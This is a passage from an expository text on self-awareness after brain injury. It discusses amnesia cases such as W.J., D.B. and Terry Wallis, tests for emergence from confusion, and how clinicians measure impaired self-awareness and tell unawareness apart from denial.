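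In the second study, Nakase-Richardson, Yablon and colleagues (2009) compared different kinds of yes-or-no question in 144 patients and found that questions about the patient's own name were the easiest. Patients who were not confused always got them right, but only 75% to 78% of confused patients did at their first assessment. Since a guess would be right half the time, the share who could reliably confirm their own name may have been closer to half.

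These patients were awake and responsive, so a wrong answer about their own name is not evidence that they were unconscious. It is also weak evidence that they lacked self-consciousness, because a confused patient may lose track of the question, keep nodding because she nodded at the last one, or mix up the signals for yes and no.

Because the standard requires perfect scores, one such lapse is enough to fail a patient. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of getting each question right, and her mistakes are independent. Her chance of answering all 12 correctly is 0.9¹², or about 28%. Even at 95% accuracy, she would pass only about 54% of the time. The strict standard does make passing by luck very unlikely, since a patient who guessed every answer would pass only once in 4,096 attempts. Allowing one mistake in each set of six would raise the first patient's chance to about 78%, while a guesser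 would still pass only about once in 84 attempts.

Nakase-Richardson and colleagues recommend reconsidering both the threshold and the type of question. Their case is strong if emergence is meant to mark the return of consciousness. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* associates emergence with "full consciousness recovery", yet most patients are still confused when they emerge. A strict standard is easier to defend if it is only meant to show when doctors can rely on a patient's answers, because a doctor who asks whether a patient is in pain or wants a treatment to stop needs to know that a nod means yes.

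A patient who fails the questions still counts as conscious, but researchers may use her answers to classify her as either minimally conscious or confused. The questions don't have to be about her; she can pass by correctly saying whether the doctor is touching his ear.

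## Knowing who one is after losing memory

A patient's name, the place and the date are only a small part of what most people know about themselves. She may also know that she is stubborn and remember losing an argument last summer. Psychologists attribute her memory of the argument to *episodic memory*, the memory of particular events in one's life. They attribute her knowledge that she is stubborn to *semantic memory*, which holds facts, including facts about oneself, that one can know without remembering how one learned them. Brain injuries often damage episodic memory much more than semantic memory, so studying people with amnesia can show how much of the autobiographical self survives without remembered events.

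### A student who forgot her first term

W.J. was 18 and had just begun her second term at college when she fell and suffered a concussion. A brain scan showed nothing wrong. Five days later, she could not remember any events from the previous six or seven months, roughly her whole time at college, and her memory had gaps going back about four years. She still knew which classes she had taken and the names of her teachers and friends. In *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996) used her case to test whether people need to remember how they have behaved in order to know what they are like.

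To measure the amnesia, an experimenter read W.J. 24 common words, such as "car" and "lonely", and gave her a minute after each to describe and date an event from her life that the word brought to mind. She recalled only one event from the past year. When the experimenter asked for events from the last six months only, she recalled none, while three other female students found one for 96% of the words. This is slightly puzzling, because her memory for new events seemed to have failed for only about 45 minutes after the fall. She should have remembered something from the five days before the test, unless she thought the question was about her life before the accident.

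Four weeks later, her memories had come back. Of the events she now recalled, 83% were from the past year, compared with 77% for the other students.

On both occasions, W.J. also rated how well each of 80 adjectives had described her since she arrived at college. The correlation between her two sets of ratings was 0.74, about the same as the 0.78 for two other women who rated themselves twice. If people work out their traits from memories of their own behaviour, her ratings should have changed when those memories returned. Her first set of ratings also had a correlation of 0.65 with her boyfriend's ratings of her, the same as for two comparison couples. She accepted 19 traits with an unflattering side, such as "boring", and rejected eight flattering ones, such as "sociable", so she was not just flattering herself.

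W.J. seems to have known something about what she was like at college without remembering any of it. She could still remember much of her time at school, and people do not usually change very much in their first months at college, so she might have described her school self and been roughly right. To check for this, Klein and colleagues also asked her, while she still had amnesia, to rate herself as she had been at high school. Those ratings correlated only 0.53 with the college ratings she gave after her memory returned. The college ratings she had given during the amnesia matched the later ones better.

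The evidence for this is fairly weak. The difference between the two correlations was significant on a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. Klein and colleagues also accept that some of the adjectives may have reminded her of events that the cue words had not.

### K.C. and D.B.

These doubts matter less if a patient cannot remember events from any part of his life. In a motorcycle accident in 1981, K.C. lost nearly all of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is essential for remembering events. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that his intelligence and language were intact and that he kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident, but he could not relive any event. The psychologist Endel Tulving asked him twice which adjectives described him. According to Klein and colleagues, his two sets of answers agreed 78% of the time, and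 his answers matched his mother's 73% of the time. These figures are hard to judge without knowing the agreement expected by chance, which would be 50% if he had answered yes or no at random.

The accident had also changed K.C.'s personality. He had been outgoing and loved thrills, but he became quiet and reserved. He described his earlier self as other people did, so he apparently knew he had changed, although he may have known only because his family told him.

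Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, studied D.B., a 78-year-old man whose brain had been short of oxygen after his heart stopped. Two months later, he took the same kind of cue-word test as W.J. Two healthy people about his age recalled a specific event for all 24 words, but D.B. recalled none. He responded to six words, but his family said he had combined fragments from different times in his distant past.

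D.B. had also forgotten many facts. He could answer only 42% of factual questions about his own life, compared with 92% for the two healthy people, and he did not know what year he was born. He thought that British explorers had discovered North and South America around 1812. Yet he described himself about as well as the comparison group did. Klein and colleagues had expected him to have trouble with this because they had assumed that knowledge of one's own traits was part of semantic memory.

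| Person | Agreement between two self-ratings | Agreement with someone close |
|---|---|---|
| W.J. | 0.74 | 0.65 (boyfriend) |
| W.J.'s comparison group | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| D.B. | 0.69 | 0.64 (daughter) |
| D.B.'s comparison group | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| K.C. | 78% of answers | 73% of answers (mother) |

D.B.'s self-ratings had a correlation of only 0.30 with the ratings that the other participants' children gave their own parents, less than half the correlation with his daughter's ratings of him. This suggests that he was not just choosing traits that most people would attribute to any older person. He was much worse at describing his daughter than himself. His ratings of her had a correlation of 0.23 with her self-ratings, compared with 0.61 for the other parents and children. Klein and colleagues conclude that the brain has a system for knowing one's own traits that can survive when other knowledge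 is lost.

*Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* proposes instead that patients like D.B. work out the answers by introspection. D.B. might have judged how sociable he was, for example, by imagining a party and noticing whether he wanted to go. This would also explain why he found his daughter harder to describe, since he could not observe her feelings in the same way.

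Other patients do lose this knowledge. *Autobiographical memory unknown* (Wank, Robertson and colleagues, 2022) describes a man whose strokes had damaged the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, on both sides of his brain. He had trouble judging his own traits, both current and from before the strokes, but he understood the trait words and could rate another person accurately. This is almost the reverse of D.B.'s pattern, so together the two cases form a double dissociation between knowing one's own traits and knowing someone else's. This is better evidence for separate systems than D.B.'s case alone, though it still depends on two men with different injuries who took different tests.

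The man's case is also hard to explain by introspection, because he should have been able to consult his present feelings even if he had forgotten his past. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) reports a milder problem in S.G., who lost old memories after a lack of oxygen and was less certain than usual about his traits. So knowledge of one's own traits can survive the loss of remembered events, but does not always.

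Everyone described here still had reflective self-consciousness, so none of them is an example of consciousness without it. A person has to think about himself as himself to judge whether he is stubborn, and even Wank's patient could still do this in other ways. These people had lost part of the autobiographical self. K.C. and D.B. show that one part of this self can survive the loss of another, since they could say what they were like but could not relive any of the life that had made them that way.

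### Terry Wallis

Terry Wallis, from Arkansas, could remember his early life but not the two decades after a road accident in July 1984. He began to talk in June 2003, saying "Mom" and soon afterwards "Pepsi" and "milk". Voss, Giacino and Schiff (2006), who scanned his brain after he had begun to talk, provide most of the medical evidence. In *Possible axonal regrowth in late recovery from the minimally conscious state*, they report that he recovered reliable speech after 19 years in a minimally conscious state.

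Doctors made that diagnosis only in retrospect. The minimally conscious state did not become a formal diagnosis until 2002. During those years, his carers thought he was permanently unconscious, the neuroethicist Joseph Fins writes in *The Complicated Legacy of Terry Wallis and His Brain Injury*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. His family thought they had seen glimpses of awareness and asked for a neurologist to re-examine him, but were told that it would cost too much and make no difference.

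Wallis's parents later described some of these signs. His father said that about a year after the accident, Wallis shook his head violently when a doctor mentioned a bill of around $125,000. His mother told Fins that in 1993 a nursing-home aide called her in because he seemed upset after his roommate died in the night. She found him lying with his eyes wide open, and he could not sleep until she had been there all day. If these memories are accurate, he was probably conscious long before he could speak again. But both parents gave these accounts after he had started talking, which may have affected how they interpreted what they had seen.

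Most of what is known about Wallis's sense of who he was comes from the press. The Independent reported in 2003 that he had trouble understanding that it was no longer 1984. He thought Ronald Reagan was still president and Bill Clinton was still governor of Arkansas. He also asked for his grandmother, who had died, and remembered her old telephone number.

Reports differ on how long Wallis believed this. In July 2003, an Associated Press story in the Taipei Times (2003) reported that he had realised within the previous two weeks that Reagan was no longer president, and now answered "I don't know" when asked who was. But in 2006 his father said that Wallis "still thinks Ronald Reagan is president" and until recently had also insisted that he was 20, according to Live Science's *Comatose Man's Brain Rewires*.

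Both reports could be true. If Wallis had trouble keeping new information, he might have learned that Reagan had left office and then forgotten it, or given different answers on different days. None of these reports describes a formal test of his memory, so this is only a guess.

He had probably once been the age he believed he was. Press reports usually say that he was 19 at the time of the accident, but the Associated Press gave his age as 39 on 11 July 2003. If the Associated Press was right, he had turned 20 before the accident on 13 July 1984.

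After Wallis began to speak, he thought he was 20 when he was about 40. He was badly wrong about himself, but he could not have held this belief without thinking about himself, so he was not an example of consciousness without reflective self-consciousness. The years before 2003 are a more promising example. But he could not say what he thought during those years, and his family's stories are evidence that he had feelings, not of whether he could reflect on them.

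### Self-knowledge that stops at the injury

Wallis's outdated view of himself resembles what researchers have found in people with *anterograde amnesia*, who cannot form lasting new memories. The 2021 study *Who Are You?* followed seven people with a severe form of it, caused by damage to the medial temporal lobes. They completed a standard personality questionnaire repeatedly over a year, and their answers stayed stable but differed from their caregivers' ratings of them. When the caregivers rated the patients as they had been before the injury, the differences shrank but did not disappear.

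The study concludes that people can keep a stable sense of self without forming new memories, but may need new memories to update it. This fits the case of patient R, whose picture of himself also seemed to date from before his illness, according to Philippi and colleagues.

Caregivers' memories may account for part of the result in the seven patients. A wife who misses her husband as he used to be may remember him as better than he was, and he may also judge himself favorably. Their ratings would then be closer even if his view of himself were not out of date. K.C. may be an exception to the pattern, since he seems to have known that he had become more reserved. He may have learned this as a fact after hearing it many times, without remembering any of the conversations.

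These patients had plainly been conscious since their injuries but could not remember what they had experienced. Wallis may have had the same problem, or he may have had few experiences to remember. Either would leave him believing he was 20, so his belief is not evidence about how much he experienced during those 19 years.

### Feeling that one has just woken up

Some people with severe amnesia have an outdated view of themselves and also feel that they have only just become conscious. Servais, Gérard and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients*, describe two men and a woman in Toulouse, aged 45 to 54. Their immune systems had attacked their brains and inflamed the hippocampus on both sides. One of the men could not give his address or his sons' ages.

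All three repeatedly felt that they had just woken up, although they had not been asleep. One of the men compared it to waking "from a three-minute nap", and the woman said, "I feel like I'm re-existing today." A better-known patient, Clive Wearing, had a similar experience after a herpes infection damaged his brain. He wrote in his diary again and again that he was now awake.

Servais and colleagues name the condition after the psychologist William James, who described consciousness as an unbroken stream. They suggest that memory normally connects each moment of experience to the one before, and that sudden damage to the hippocampus and related areas may break this connection. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

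A simpler possible explanation is that the patients' experience flows normally from one second to the next, but when they try to remember what happened a few minutes ago, they find nothing and conclude that they must have been unconscious. They could finish their sentences and answer questions, so they evidently remembered the last few seconds.

Which explanation is right matters for understanding minimal self-awareness. The philosopher Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, thought that the most basic layer of mental life connects the present to the moment just past and the moment about to come. If Servais and colleagues are right, this layer can break down while a person can still talk about herself. If the simpler explanation is right, the layer is intact and the patients are only drawing a false conclusion about their recent past.

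Most people with severe amnesia do not report this feeling, which is a difficulty for the simpler explanation. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder linked to a lack of vitamin B1, generally do not, although they have just as much reason to conclude that they have been asleep. But Servais and colleagues accept that doctors may have missed other cases. H.M., who could not form lasting new memories after an operation on both temporal lobes, often said that his state was "like waking from a dream". It is unclear whether he had the same sudden feeling or was only using a favourite phrase. Klein and colleagues write that he nevertheless kept a continuous sense of his identity, so a person can perhaps know who he is without feeling that he has been awake all along.

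Whatever the explanation, the Toulouse patients could clearly reflect on their experience, and two of the three remarked on how strange it was.

### Whether recovery repeats development

Wallis's brain scans raised the possibility that an injured adult brain recovers partly by growing as a child's does. Voss and colleagues measured how water moves through the brain's *white matter*, mainly the long fibres that connect nerve cells. Water moves more easily along these fibres than across them, so movement mostly in one direction suggests that the fibres are dense and well aligned.

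Compared with 20 healthy people, Wallis had widespread brain damage, which did not change in the 18 months between his two scans. But in the first scan, large areas towards the back of his brain had a stronger directional preference than normal, and this preference had weakened by the second. Over the same period, the preference grew stronger in the middle of his cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. This part also used more energy, and his movements had improved markedly.

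Voss and colleagues propose that nerve fibres grew back. Live Science called the results the first proof that Wallis's brain had rewired itself. But in HealthDay's *Doctors Probe 'Miracle' Rebirth of a Long-Dormant Mind*, Schiff, one of the researchers, described the idea as a hypothesis. HealthDay also reports that a medicine Wallis began taking about two years before he spoke may have helped.

Diagnostic Imaging's *Conversation resumes after 19 years* (2006) reports that Wallis could already talk a little at the time of his first scan. The scans therefore cannot show what brought back his speech. A second patient, who had spent six years in the minimally conscious state, also had unusual white matter structures, but these did not correspond to any improvement. The clearest link between Wallis's scans and his recovery concerned movement, not self-awareness.

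Fins points out that this kind of growth normally happens in children's developing brains. He argues that if recovery repeats development, rehabilitation should perhaps last as long as a child's education, instead of ending when an insurance company stops paying. He makes no claim about the order in which abilities return.

But if recovery repeated development in that respect too, self-awareness should return in the order children acquire it. A patient would first regain a sense of her own body, then recognise herself in a mirror and call herself "me", and only later understand that she has a past and a future. At each stage, she should know roughly as much about herself as a child at the same stage.

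Wallis does not fit this prediction well. His first word was "Mom", like many babies', but later that month he told his daughter, "I love you." Children usually start using words such as "me" about a year after their first words. "I love you" is a stock phrase, so it may not show that he had full command of "I". But he also remembered things from a past that a toddler doesn't have, such as his grandmother's telephone number and driving a car in reverse because its transmission had failed.

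W.J.'s older memories were available before her recent ones, as is typical after a head injury. This may make her recovery look more like a repetition of development, but the sequence follows the order in which she stored her memories, not the order in which children gain new abilities, and she could think about herself throughout.

Even if patients regained self-awareness in the same order that children develop it, that would not be strong evidence that recovery repeats development. Recognizing oneself in delayed film is harder for everyone than recognizing oneself in a mirror, so both young children and confused adults should manage it later.

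A better test would use abilities that are hard for children but easy for adults. Toddlers can name many objects before they master "me", whereas adults have used it for most of their lives. If recovering adults regularly named objects correctly but still misused "me", this similarity to children would be surprising, and so better evidence for the idea, unless the patients simply had damage to the parts of the brain that handle grammar.

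A deeper problem with the comparison is that adults already know a great deal about themselves. A one-year-old who cannot say how old she is has never learned her age, whereas Wallis had learned his but not updated it. W.J. regained months of memories within a few weeks, far too quickly to have relearned them all. An adult who seems to lack self-consciousness may therefore have only lost access to what she knows about herself, which makes her a poor match for an infant who has yet to learn any of it.

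H.C. is closer to the infant's position than W.J. or Wallis. She has developmental amnesia, which begins early in life, so she had to form an idea of herself without normal memory for events. In a master's thesis, Halilova (2019) compared her with people her own age. Like them, H.C. thought her personality had changed more in the past five years than it would in the next five. She had apparently come to see herself as someone who changes over time, despite her amnesia.

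## Awareness of one's own impairments after brain injury

Unlike Terry Wallis, who was wrong about his age, many people with brain injuries know their age, the date and what happened to them, but are wrong about what they can still do. *Clinician reports of self-awareness after traumatic brain injury* (Mamman, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes several examples from the records of 67 patients at a rehabilitation centre in British Columbia. A 61-year-old woman who had injured her brain in a fall had trouble communicating during a task, but this did not worry her. When a therapist drafted a plan for returning to work more slowly than her three-week schedule, she turned it down because she felt she did not need more time. A 48-year-old man said he had been adjusting his own blood sugar for years and could keep doing so at home. When a nurse watched him use a glucose meter, he could not get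 a reading and refused to try again.

Both are examples of *impaired self-awareness*. Clinicians call it *anosognosia* when it concerns one specific deficit, such as paralysis or blindness. These patients are fully conscious, so if they also lacked self-consciousness, they would support the argument from timelines much more clearly than patients who can barely respond.

### How common it is

Estimates of how many people have impaired self-awareness after a brain injury range from about a fifth to nearly all. *Impaired self-awareness after traumatic brain injury* (Dromer, Kheloufi and Azouvi, 2021), a review of 95 articles, puts the figure at 30% to 50% for moderate to severe head injuries. *The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale* (Bivona, Ciurli and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 76% to 97% for severe brain injuries. *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases*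 (Prigatano and Sherer, 2020) estimates that 20% to 25% of patients have a clinically significant form after the early stages of recovery, one that leads them to make choices that harm their treatment, work or relationships.

These figures differ partly because researchers count different things. *Impaired Self-Awareness After Traumatic Brain Injury*, a clinical review with almost the same title as Dromer's, describes a study in which 97% of 66 patients had impaired self-awareness, counting any degree of impairment. The patients were also attending a programme to help them return to ordinary life, and such programmes tend to attract people whose thinking is only mildly impaired but who are doing badly because they lack insight. Results also depend on the test. In a study of 80 outpatients that Prigatano and Sherer cite, 26% fell into the most severe category on one common measure, but only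 12% did on another.

Everyone with a moderate or severe head injury has impaired self-awareness while still confused, according to the clinical review. Once the confusion clears, many patients describe themselves as they were before the accident, as the people with severe amnesia tended to do. But more than a quarter of patients in early recovery rate their abilities as *better* than before the injury. A self-image that hasn't been updated since the accident cannot explain this, because it should lead a patient to answer "about the same". Some of these patients may have misunderstood the question and compared themselves with how they were a few weeks earlier, when they were much more ill.

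### Knowing about a problem and noticing it

Clinicians distinguish several ways a patient can be aware of a problem. In a model by Crosson and colleagues, awareness forms a pyramid with three levels.

- With *intellectual awareness*, she can say that her memory is poor, perhaps only because her family has told her so.
- With *emergent awareness*, she realises that she has forgotten the rice when she smells it burning.
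- With *anticipatory awareness*, she expects to forget the rice and sets a timer before she starts.

Each level of the pyramid depends on the one below, so she should not be able to recognise a problem when it happens unless she knows she has it, or anticipate it unless she can recognise it when it happens.

Toglia and Kirk draw a different distinction, between what a person knows before starting a task and what she notices while doing it. The knowledge includes her beliefs about her own abilities and about what such tasks involve. They call the second part *online awareness*, which covers noticing errors and judging how difficult the task is proving. In their model, each part can influence the other, and neither is the foundation of the other. The woman can learn that her memory is poor by noticing that she has burned the rice, and knowing this can lead her to check the pan more often.

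Abreu, Seale and colleagues (2001), in *Levels of self-awareness after acute brain injury*, tested the pyramid by asking 55 people with brain injuries about tasks such as dressing, planning meals and managing money. The patients overrated themselves at all three levels, but the researchers found no statistical support for a hierarchy. They accept that the way they defined and measured the levels may explain this result, so the study is only modest evidence against the pyramid.

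Better evidence would be a patient who noticed her mistakes as they happened but did not know, when asked later, that she had a problem. Prigatano and Sherer describe something close to this, in which patients doing practical tasks can become briefly aware of a limitation they had not previously noticed or remembered. If a patient with a poor memory forgets this by the next day, she has had emergent awareness but may never gain lasting intellectual awareness.

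The pyramid also fits childhood development poorly. One-year-olds' brains seem to register mistakes long before children can describe what they are good or bad at. Monitoring therefore seems to develop before general knowledge of one's abilities, whereas the pyramid has this knowledge at its base. But an injured adult, unlike a one-year-old, can learn about her deficits from other people, so the order may be different in patients.

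### Questionnaires, interviews and observation

Researchers mostly measure awareness by comparing a patient's answers with someone else's, having a clinician interview the patient, or watching the patient do a task.

| Measure | What it covers | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Patient Competency Rating Scale | 30 questions about how easily the patient can do things, such as prepare meals, remember names, notice having upset someone or keep from being depressed | 1 ("can't do") to 5 ("can do with ease"); total 30 to 150 |
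| Awareness Questionnaire | 17 questions in the patient and family forms about how the patient's abilities compare with those before the injury | 1 ("much worse") to 5 ("much better"); total 17 to 85, with 51 meaning no change |
| Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview | The patient's deficits, their effects on daily life and whether the patient's goals are realistic | 0 to 3 for each area; higher is worse |
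| Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale | Knowing about, noticing and anticipating problems with movement, thinking, emotion and behaviour, or other functions such as swallowing | 0 if the patient recognises a problem unprompted, 1 if a cue is necessary, 2 if even a cue does not help |
| Error detection | Mistakes during a practical task | How many the patient notices or corrects |

The two questionnaires can give different results for the same person. A man who has always been bad with names might say on the competency scale that he finds them hard to remember, but truthfully answer "about the same" on the Awareness Questionnaire. When Sherer and colleagues gave both to the same people, the correlation between the two was 0.50 for patients' self-ratings, 0.62 for families' ratings and 0.69 for clinicians' ratings.

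In the Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview, the interviewer starts with questions such as whether the patient has changed since the accident, follows up with prompts, and then scores the answers. This can reveal partial awareness, as when a patient can list the problems his wife has noticed but does not believe he has them. A patient who is still in hospital may be hard to score, because he may not yet have had a chance to discover what he can no longer do.

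Questionnaires and interviews are unsuitable for patients with severe language or memory problems. They also depend on what patients say, and a patient who expects an honest answer to delay his return to driving has a reason to hide his impairments.

Watching patients avoids this problem. In an early experiment described in the clinical review, Hart and colleagues filmed people with head injuries making toast, wrapping a present and packing a lunchbox. The researchers counted the mistakes each person tried to correct, and looked for exclamations, facial expressions and gestures that showed the person had noticed one. In later studies, a therapist watched patients cook and waited 5 to 10 seconds after an error before giving a hint, so that patients had time to correct it themselves.

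This method resembles the experiments with infants who searched longer when they had chosen the right box, and it has the same weakness. A patient who sees smoke and grabs the toast has noticed something about the toast, but she may not have thought about herself.

The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale combines all these sources of information. A therapist scores it after up to ten sessions with the patient and after asking the physiotherapist and a relative how the patient behaves elsewhere. Bivona and colleagues compared the scale's scores for 25 patients in Rome with the judgement of a neuropsychologist who had about 30 years' experience. The scale accounted for 53% of the variation in her overall ratings. Adding the competency scale raised this to 63%, and adding the interview made no further difference.

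The result is promising, but the ratings were not fully independent. Although the neuropsychologist did not know the therapists' scores, she too had relied on physiotherapists and relatives. If a relative told both her and the therapist that a patient kept trying to walk unaided, their ratings would tend to agree whether or not the relative was right.

Outside research, many clinicians use none of these measures. Cheng, Tsow and Schmidt (2023) surveyed 14 occupational therapists for *Understanding the Barriers of Implementing a Self-Awareness Assessment in Occupational Therapy Practice*. None had used a formal test of self-awareness with a client in the previous three months, and most had never heard of one.

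### A discrepancy score in numbers

Most of the research relies on discrepancy scores. Suppose the man from the motorcycle crash is no longer confused, and six months after his injury he and his wife each complete the Patient Competency Rating Scale about him. He gives himself an average of 4 on the 30 questions, a total of 120. She gives him a total of 95. Subtracting her rating from his gives:

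discrepancy = 120 − 95 = +25

A positive score means he rates himself more highly than she rates him. Researchers once treated a difference of 9 or 10 points as a sign of a clinically significant problem. Prigatano and Sherer think 20 points is a better threshold, and the man's score exceeds both.

The score depends as much on his wife's rating as on his own, and mood can affect either.

| Situation | His rating | Her rating | His minus hers |
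|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 120 | 95 | +25 |
| She is hopeful and has seen him only in hospital | 120 | 110 | +10 |
| She is exhausted from caring for him | 120 | 80 | +40 |
| He is depressed | 98 | 95 | +3 |

In the second and third rows, his view of himself has not changed, but he falls well below the threshold in one and far above it in the other. In the last row, he seems to have almost perfect insight, but he may have marked himself down on every question because he feels worthless, and still have no idea that his memory is poor. A total can also hide errors that cancel out. If he overrates his memory by 15 points and underrates his control of his emotions by 15, his score is zero.

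Relatives' hopefulness may have affected their ratings in the Rome study. Patients' and relatives' ratings differed by an average of −0.2, which suggests almost perfect agreement, but the same patients averaged 3.8 out of 9 on the interview, where 0 means no problem. Individual differences ranged from −22 to 24, so patients who overrated themselves and patients who underrated themselves could also have cancelled each other out in the average.

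In a study of 62 people with long-standing head injuries, Kelley, Sullivan and colleagues (2014, *Self-awareness and neurobehavioral outcomes*) found that relatives who reported worse symptoms in the injured person also felt more burdened. The burden may have made them judge the symptoms more harshly, or the worse symptoms may have made caring harder.

A clinician's rating can replace a relative's, but the clinician did not know the patient before the injury and rarely sees him at home or at work. Comparing the patient's predictions with his test results removes the need for a second rater, though a memory test in a quiet room may be a poor guide to whether he will remember to collect his children from school.

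Researchers do not agree on which rating to subtract from the other. Jacus (2017), in *Awareness, apathy, and depression in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment*, subtracted the patient's rating from the caregiver's, so a negative score means poor awareness. Quinzi, Bandiera and colleagues (2026), in *Post-traumatic amnesia is associated with increased arousal and reactivity symptoms*, describe the same subtraction but count a score of 5 or more as poor awareness, which only makes sense if they subtracted the relative's rating from the patient's. They report that patients with poorer awareness had fewer symptoms of being on edge. If they had subtracted the ratings as they describe, the same data would mean that patients with poorer awareness had more of these symptoms.

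### Unawareness and denial

The man who refused to try his glucose meter again may not have known that he had a problem, or he may have half known it and found it too upsetting to face. Mamman and colleagues interpreted his behaviour as avoidance and denial, possibly a way of coping.

Prigatano and Sherer think clinicians can distinguish unawareness from denial by how a patient reacts when someone points out a deficit. An unaware patient tends to look puzzled or indifferent, and does not argue because he sees nothing to argue about. A patient in denial may admit that his memory is bad but insist that it does not affect his work, complain that the test was unfair, or get angry and demand to talk about something else. They consider an attempt to stop other people discussing the problem the most telling sign of denial.

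Clinicians can also rate this on a scale with ten signs of unawareness and ten of denial. They rate each sign that is present up to 10, so a patient can score up to 100 for each condition, and can have both. In *Impaired self-awareness and denial of disability in a community sample*, Terneusen, Winkens and colleagues (2021) used the scale with 78 people in the Netherlands who had suffered a head injury an average of three years earlier. Pairs of raters agreed closely. The average scores were low, at 13 for unawareness and 9 for denial.

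If unawareness comes directly from brain damage and denial is a defence against anxiety, only unawareness should be worse after more severe injuries. The Dutch results fit this prediction. Patients with higher unawareness scores tended to have had longer post-traumatic amnesia (a correlation of 0.37) and to do worse on tests of thinking. Denial scores were almost unrelated to the length of the amnesia (0.08).

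The evidence that the denial score measures denial is weaker. Patients with higher scores were less anxious, as one would expect if denial protects people from anxiety, but the correlation was only −0.22. If the score measured a defence mechanism, it should also have correlated with separate measures of avoidance and psychological defences, but it did not. Only 42% of the people the researchers approached agreed to take part, and some refused because they did not want to discuss their disabilities, so the study probably missed the people most in denial.

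The signs of denial are also ambiguous. Someone who sincerely believes his memory is excellent has good reason to think a memory test he does badly on is unfair, and may well get annoyed when his family keeps raising the subject. A clinician who took his anger as a sign of denial would be assuming that he knew, at some level, that his family was right.

The distinction between unawareness and denial matters for treatment. Prigatano and Sherer recommend giving an unaware patient tasks that matter to him, asking him to track how he does and letting him compare the results with what he expected. They advise against doing this with a patient in denial until he can cope with the distress, because it would force him to face what he is trying to avoid.

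The distinction also affects whether unawareness counts as a failure of self-consciousness. A patient who steers every conversation away from his memory must have some idea that there is something to avoid. He is therefore protecting his picture of himself, which takes a good deal of self-consciousness.

### Whether insight hurts

Several studies have found that patients with better insight feel worse. Geytenbeek, Fleming and colleagues (2017), in *The occurrence of early impaired self-awareness after traumatic brain injury*, followed 81 adults after they left hospital. Those who were more aware of their impairments were more anxious when they left, and more stressed both then and three and six months later. But they were doing better in their work, relationships and daily lives.

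Part of the explanation is probably that it is upsetting to realise how much one has lost, but the way researchers measure awareness would produce some of the same pattern by itself. Patients reported both their abilities and their distress. Someone who tends to play down his problems will say that his memory is fine and that he is not anxious. A depressed patient will exaggerate both problems, and so seem to have more insight than he has. The results of Quinzi and colleagues are open to the same objection, because their patients described their own symptoms in an interview.

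Patients' happiness seems to depend on their own view of their condition. Kelley and colleagues found that patients who reported fewer neurological symptoms were more satisfied with their lives, even though their relatives often disagreed with them about the symptoms.

### How insight changes over time

Hart and colleagues' study is one of the largest to measure the same patients' awareness twice. They used questionnaires to compare how 123 people with moderate or severe head injuries and their families rated the patients' impairments, about 45 days after the injury and again at one year. The differences were smaller at one year, but patients still rated themselves as less impaired than their families rated them.

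A discrepancy can shrink without any improvement in insight. Suppose the man from the motorcycle crash rates himself 120 at both tests, while his wife's rating rises from 95 to 110 because his memory has improved. His discrepancy score falls from +25 to +10 because his abilities are now closer to his own rating of them, even though he understands himself no better than before.

This probably does not explain all the improvement Hart and colleagues found, because the correlation between patients' and families' ratings also rose over the year. If patients had merely got better while their opinions of themselves stayed the same, we would have no particular reason to expect those with worse problems to start rating themselves lower than other patients did.

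A study of 60 people, most of whom had moderate to severe injuries, supports the same conclusion with a different method. Researchers gave the Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview up to three times, at three, six and twelve months, and scores improved over the year. Because an interviewer scores the patient's own answers, this result does not depend on a relative's opinion. Geytenbeek and colleagues also found improvement, with impaired awareness in 69% of patients when they left hospital and in 54% of those still taking part six months later. The true improvement may be smaller, because patients who are unaware of their impairments have less reason to stay in the study.

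#### Which areas recover first

Patients are usually most accurate about their physical problems. At 45 days, patients in Hart's study already agreed fairly well with their families about movement and the senses, and this agreement did not change significantly over the year. They were initially less aware of problems with thinking, and with emotion and behaviour. Their awareness of these problems improved, but gaps remained in both areas at one year.

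Awareness of physical problems comes first only in the sense that it was already good when the study began. Some patients may have had it as soon as they stopped being confused. Awareness of emotional and behavioural problems improved the most, but it also had the most room to improve, so it is not necessarily the next to recover.

The order beyond that is uncertain. Hart's results cannot confirm the claim in *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* that awareness of emotions and social life lags behind, because the Awareness Questionnaire groups questions about behaviour and emotion together.

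Kelley and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in 62 patients who had left rehabilitation 5 to 16 years earlier. The patients still reported fewer neurological symptoms than their relatives observed in them, and they overrated how well they managed at work and at home. But they agreed with their relatives about their own emotional distress and social lives. The researchers tested them only once, so it is unclear whether this agreement had taken years to develop. Agreement about distress may also be a poor sign of insight, because relatives learn much of what they know about a patient's feelings from the patient.

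Physical problems should be easier to recognise, since a patient with a weak leg notices it every time he stands up. A patient who forgets an appointment may notice nothing, because forgetting an appointment feels the same as not having one. The Brain Injury Association of America's *Awareness of deficits in inpatient rehabilitation* points out that someone who has become rude may not realise it. He would have to read other people's reactions to find out, and the injury may have impaired that ability too. In one study in the clinical review, patients who were worse at understanding other people also had poorer self-awareness.

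But this pattern may apply mainly to head injuries. After a stroke, some people insist that they can move a paralysed arm or leg, and Prigatano and Sherer cite cases in which this lasted several years. In the 19th century, the neurologist Gabriel Anton described patients who were blind because of brain damage and did not know it. Blindness and a paralysed arm should be among the easiest deficits to notice, so these patients must lack more than opportunities to find out. The damage has probably affected whatever normally enables people to detect that a limb has not moved or that they cannot see.

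#### Who does not improve

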